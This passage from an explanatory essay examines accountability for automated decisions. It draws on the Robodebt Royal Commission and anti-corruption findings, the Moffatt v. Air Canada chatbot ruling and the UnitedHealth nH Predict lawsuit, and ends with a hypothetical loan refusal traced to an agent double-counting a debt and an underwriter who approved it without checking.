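*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor consistent with the law on calculating income. When one recipient, Ms Masterton, went to court in February 2019, the decision she challenged was formally made by the head of the Department of Human Services, but the scheme's calculation had produced the debt. The department recalculated her debt five days after she filed her case. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), the Royal Commission found that the Department of Human Services' strategy was to avoid a court ruling on averaging. A firm that corrects a disputed decision therefore needs to keep the original calculation, which may be evidence of a fault that affects other people.

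The Royal Commission traced the arrangement to its origins. The department's analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amounts. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had warned that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a brief saying that the plan needed a change in the law. The version of the plan that went to a Cabinet committee in March didn't mention averaging and said that the way income was assessed would not change. The Royal Commission found that Morrison, by not asking about the contradiction, had allowed Cabinet to be misled.

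More than one of the four findings applied to the scheme. The department exceeded its authority, because no official could give a program the power to raise debts that the law didn't allow. Some front-line staff did their jobs and reported the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers and later wrote to the head of the department, who did not engage with her concerns. In 2017 another minister, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. This put a person back into the process, but the method was still unlawful.

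The Robodebt Royal Commission could not determine some of what had happened from the record. The department tested the process on 2,600 people in 2015, and about 60% didn't respond when it tried to contact them. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, but never sent it. The Commission thought that somebody might have told her the results orally, or that staff might have been afraid to deliver bad news. There were also no minutes of important meetings in 2014. The Commission received over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, but it still had to infer much of what happened from emails and briefs.

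Recipients were the first to suffer the consequences. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that the welfare agency took A$11,500 from one woman's bank account without warning. The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme. The government later cancelled the debts that were based on averaging and, according to The New Daily (2023), agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement.

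Individual officials faced consequences much later. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people referred to the Commission. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in the other department in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The summary found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Corruption is a narrower test than responsibility, so that finding doesn't contradict the Royal Commission's criticisms of them.

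The anti-corruption body didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal court and the other evidence was insufficient. Minutes and emails written at the time would have been more useful evidence than answers given a decade later. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended standards for documenting important decisions and discussions, and a clear way for people to seek review of automated decisions. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms offer individuals better protection but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes.

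### A chatbot and a care prediction

Robodebt took years to unravel, but a person harmed by a program doesn't always need to know how it worked. Jake Moffatt relied on incorrect information from Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline refused the refund he expected. An airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for them.

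In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled for Moffatt in a case against Air Canada. The airline appeared to suggest that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission" (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The tribunal treated the chatbot, which had in practice acted as a customer adviser, as part of the airline's website. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

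The tribunal didn't have to establish why the chatbot gave that answer, which supports giving the affected person a remedy even when the record doesn't show the reason. However, this was a small claim about wrong information, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot also didn't decide whether to pay the refund, so a case about a software agent that refuses loans would raise further questions.

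The tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients' families sued the American insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for care. UnitedHealth says that the tool is only a guide and that its medical directors make the coverage decisions. The dispute is therefore over whether the tool, whose recorded role is to advise, in effect made the decisions.

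In February 2025 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims, but not those for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith. These depended on whether the insurer had followed its own plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would decide. As in the Cigna case, the court ruled on the complaint, not on evidence of how the tool worked. According to the complaint, patients who lost their cover had to pay for care themselves or go without it.

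### Who refused the loan?

Moreau investigates the refusal on 12 May and finds that the drafting agent proposed declining the application at 15:48 because the applicant's debts were too high. The agent had counted one car loan of €6,400 twice, because the loan appeared in both the credit report and the bank statements. Instructions 13, in force since 14 April, required the agent to add the debts from both sources but did not require it to check for duplicates. In 20 reruns with the loan counted twice, the agent proposed a refusal 18 times. When Moreau corrected the error, the agent proposed a refusal only twice.

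Lindqvist opened the proposal at 16:11 and confirmed it 40 seconds later without opening the bank statements. She had 500 cases that month, so her caseload doesn't explain the speed. Under the register, she could refuse a loan only after opening the documents, so she exceeded her authority. The agent followed its instructions. Adeyemi has to explain why the lender approved those instructions after tests that didn't include a loan listed in both places.

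With this record, the lender can give the applicant a direct answer:

> An underwriter refused your application on 12 May after a computer program recommended doing so. The program had counted your car loan twice. The underwriter did not open your bank statements or notice the error. Another underwriter has now examined your application and approved the loan.

The applicant doesn't need Lindqvist's name to understand this, but the lender can give it to a supervisor, along with the register entries and the test results. The agent handled about 3,300 cases under instructions 13 in those four weeks and probably proposed refusing about 1,400 of them. The lender can also search those proposed refusals for duplicate loans and contact the applicants it wrongly refused, including those who never complained.

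Now suppose that the agent worked under Lindqvist's login, that the lender overwrote its old instructions, and that nobody kept the text it received. The most the lender could truthfully write is:

> Our records show that someone or something using an underwriter's login declined your application on 12 May. We cannot establish whether a person or a program made the decision, or why. Another underwriter will now consider your application.

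A lender would be more likely to write that its underwriting team had carefully reviewed the application, a claim it couldn't support. If the applicant complained to a supervisor, Lindqvist would probably take the blame, because hers is the only name in the record. The applicant might still get the loan, but the lender wouldn't find the fault in the instructions, and the agent would keep counting other people's loans twice.
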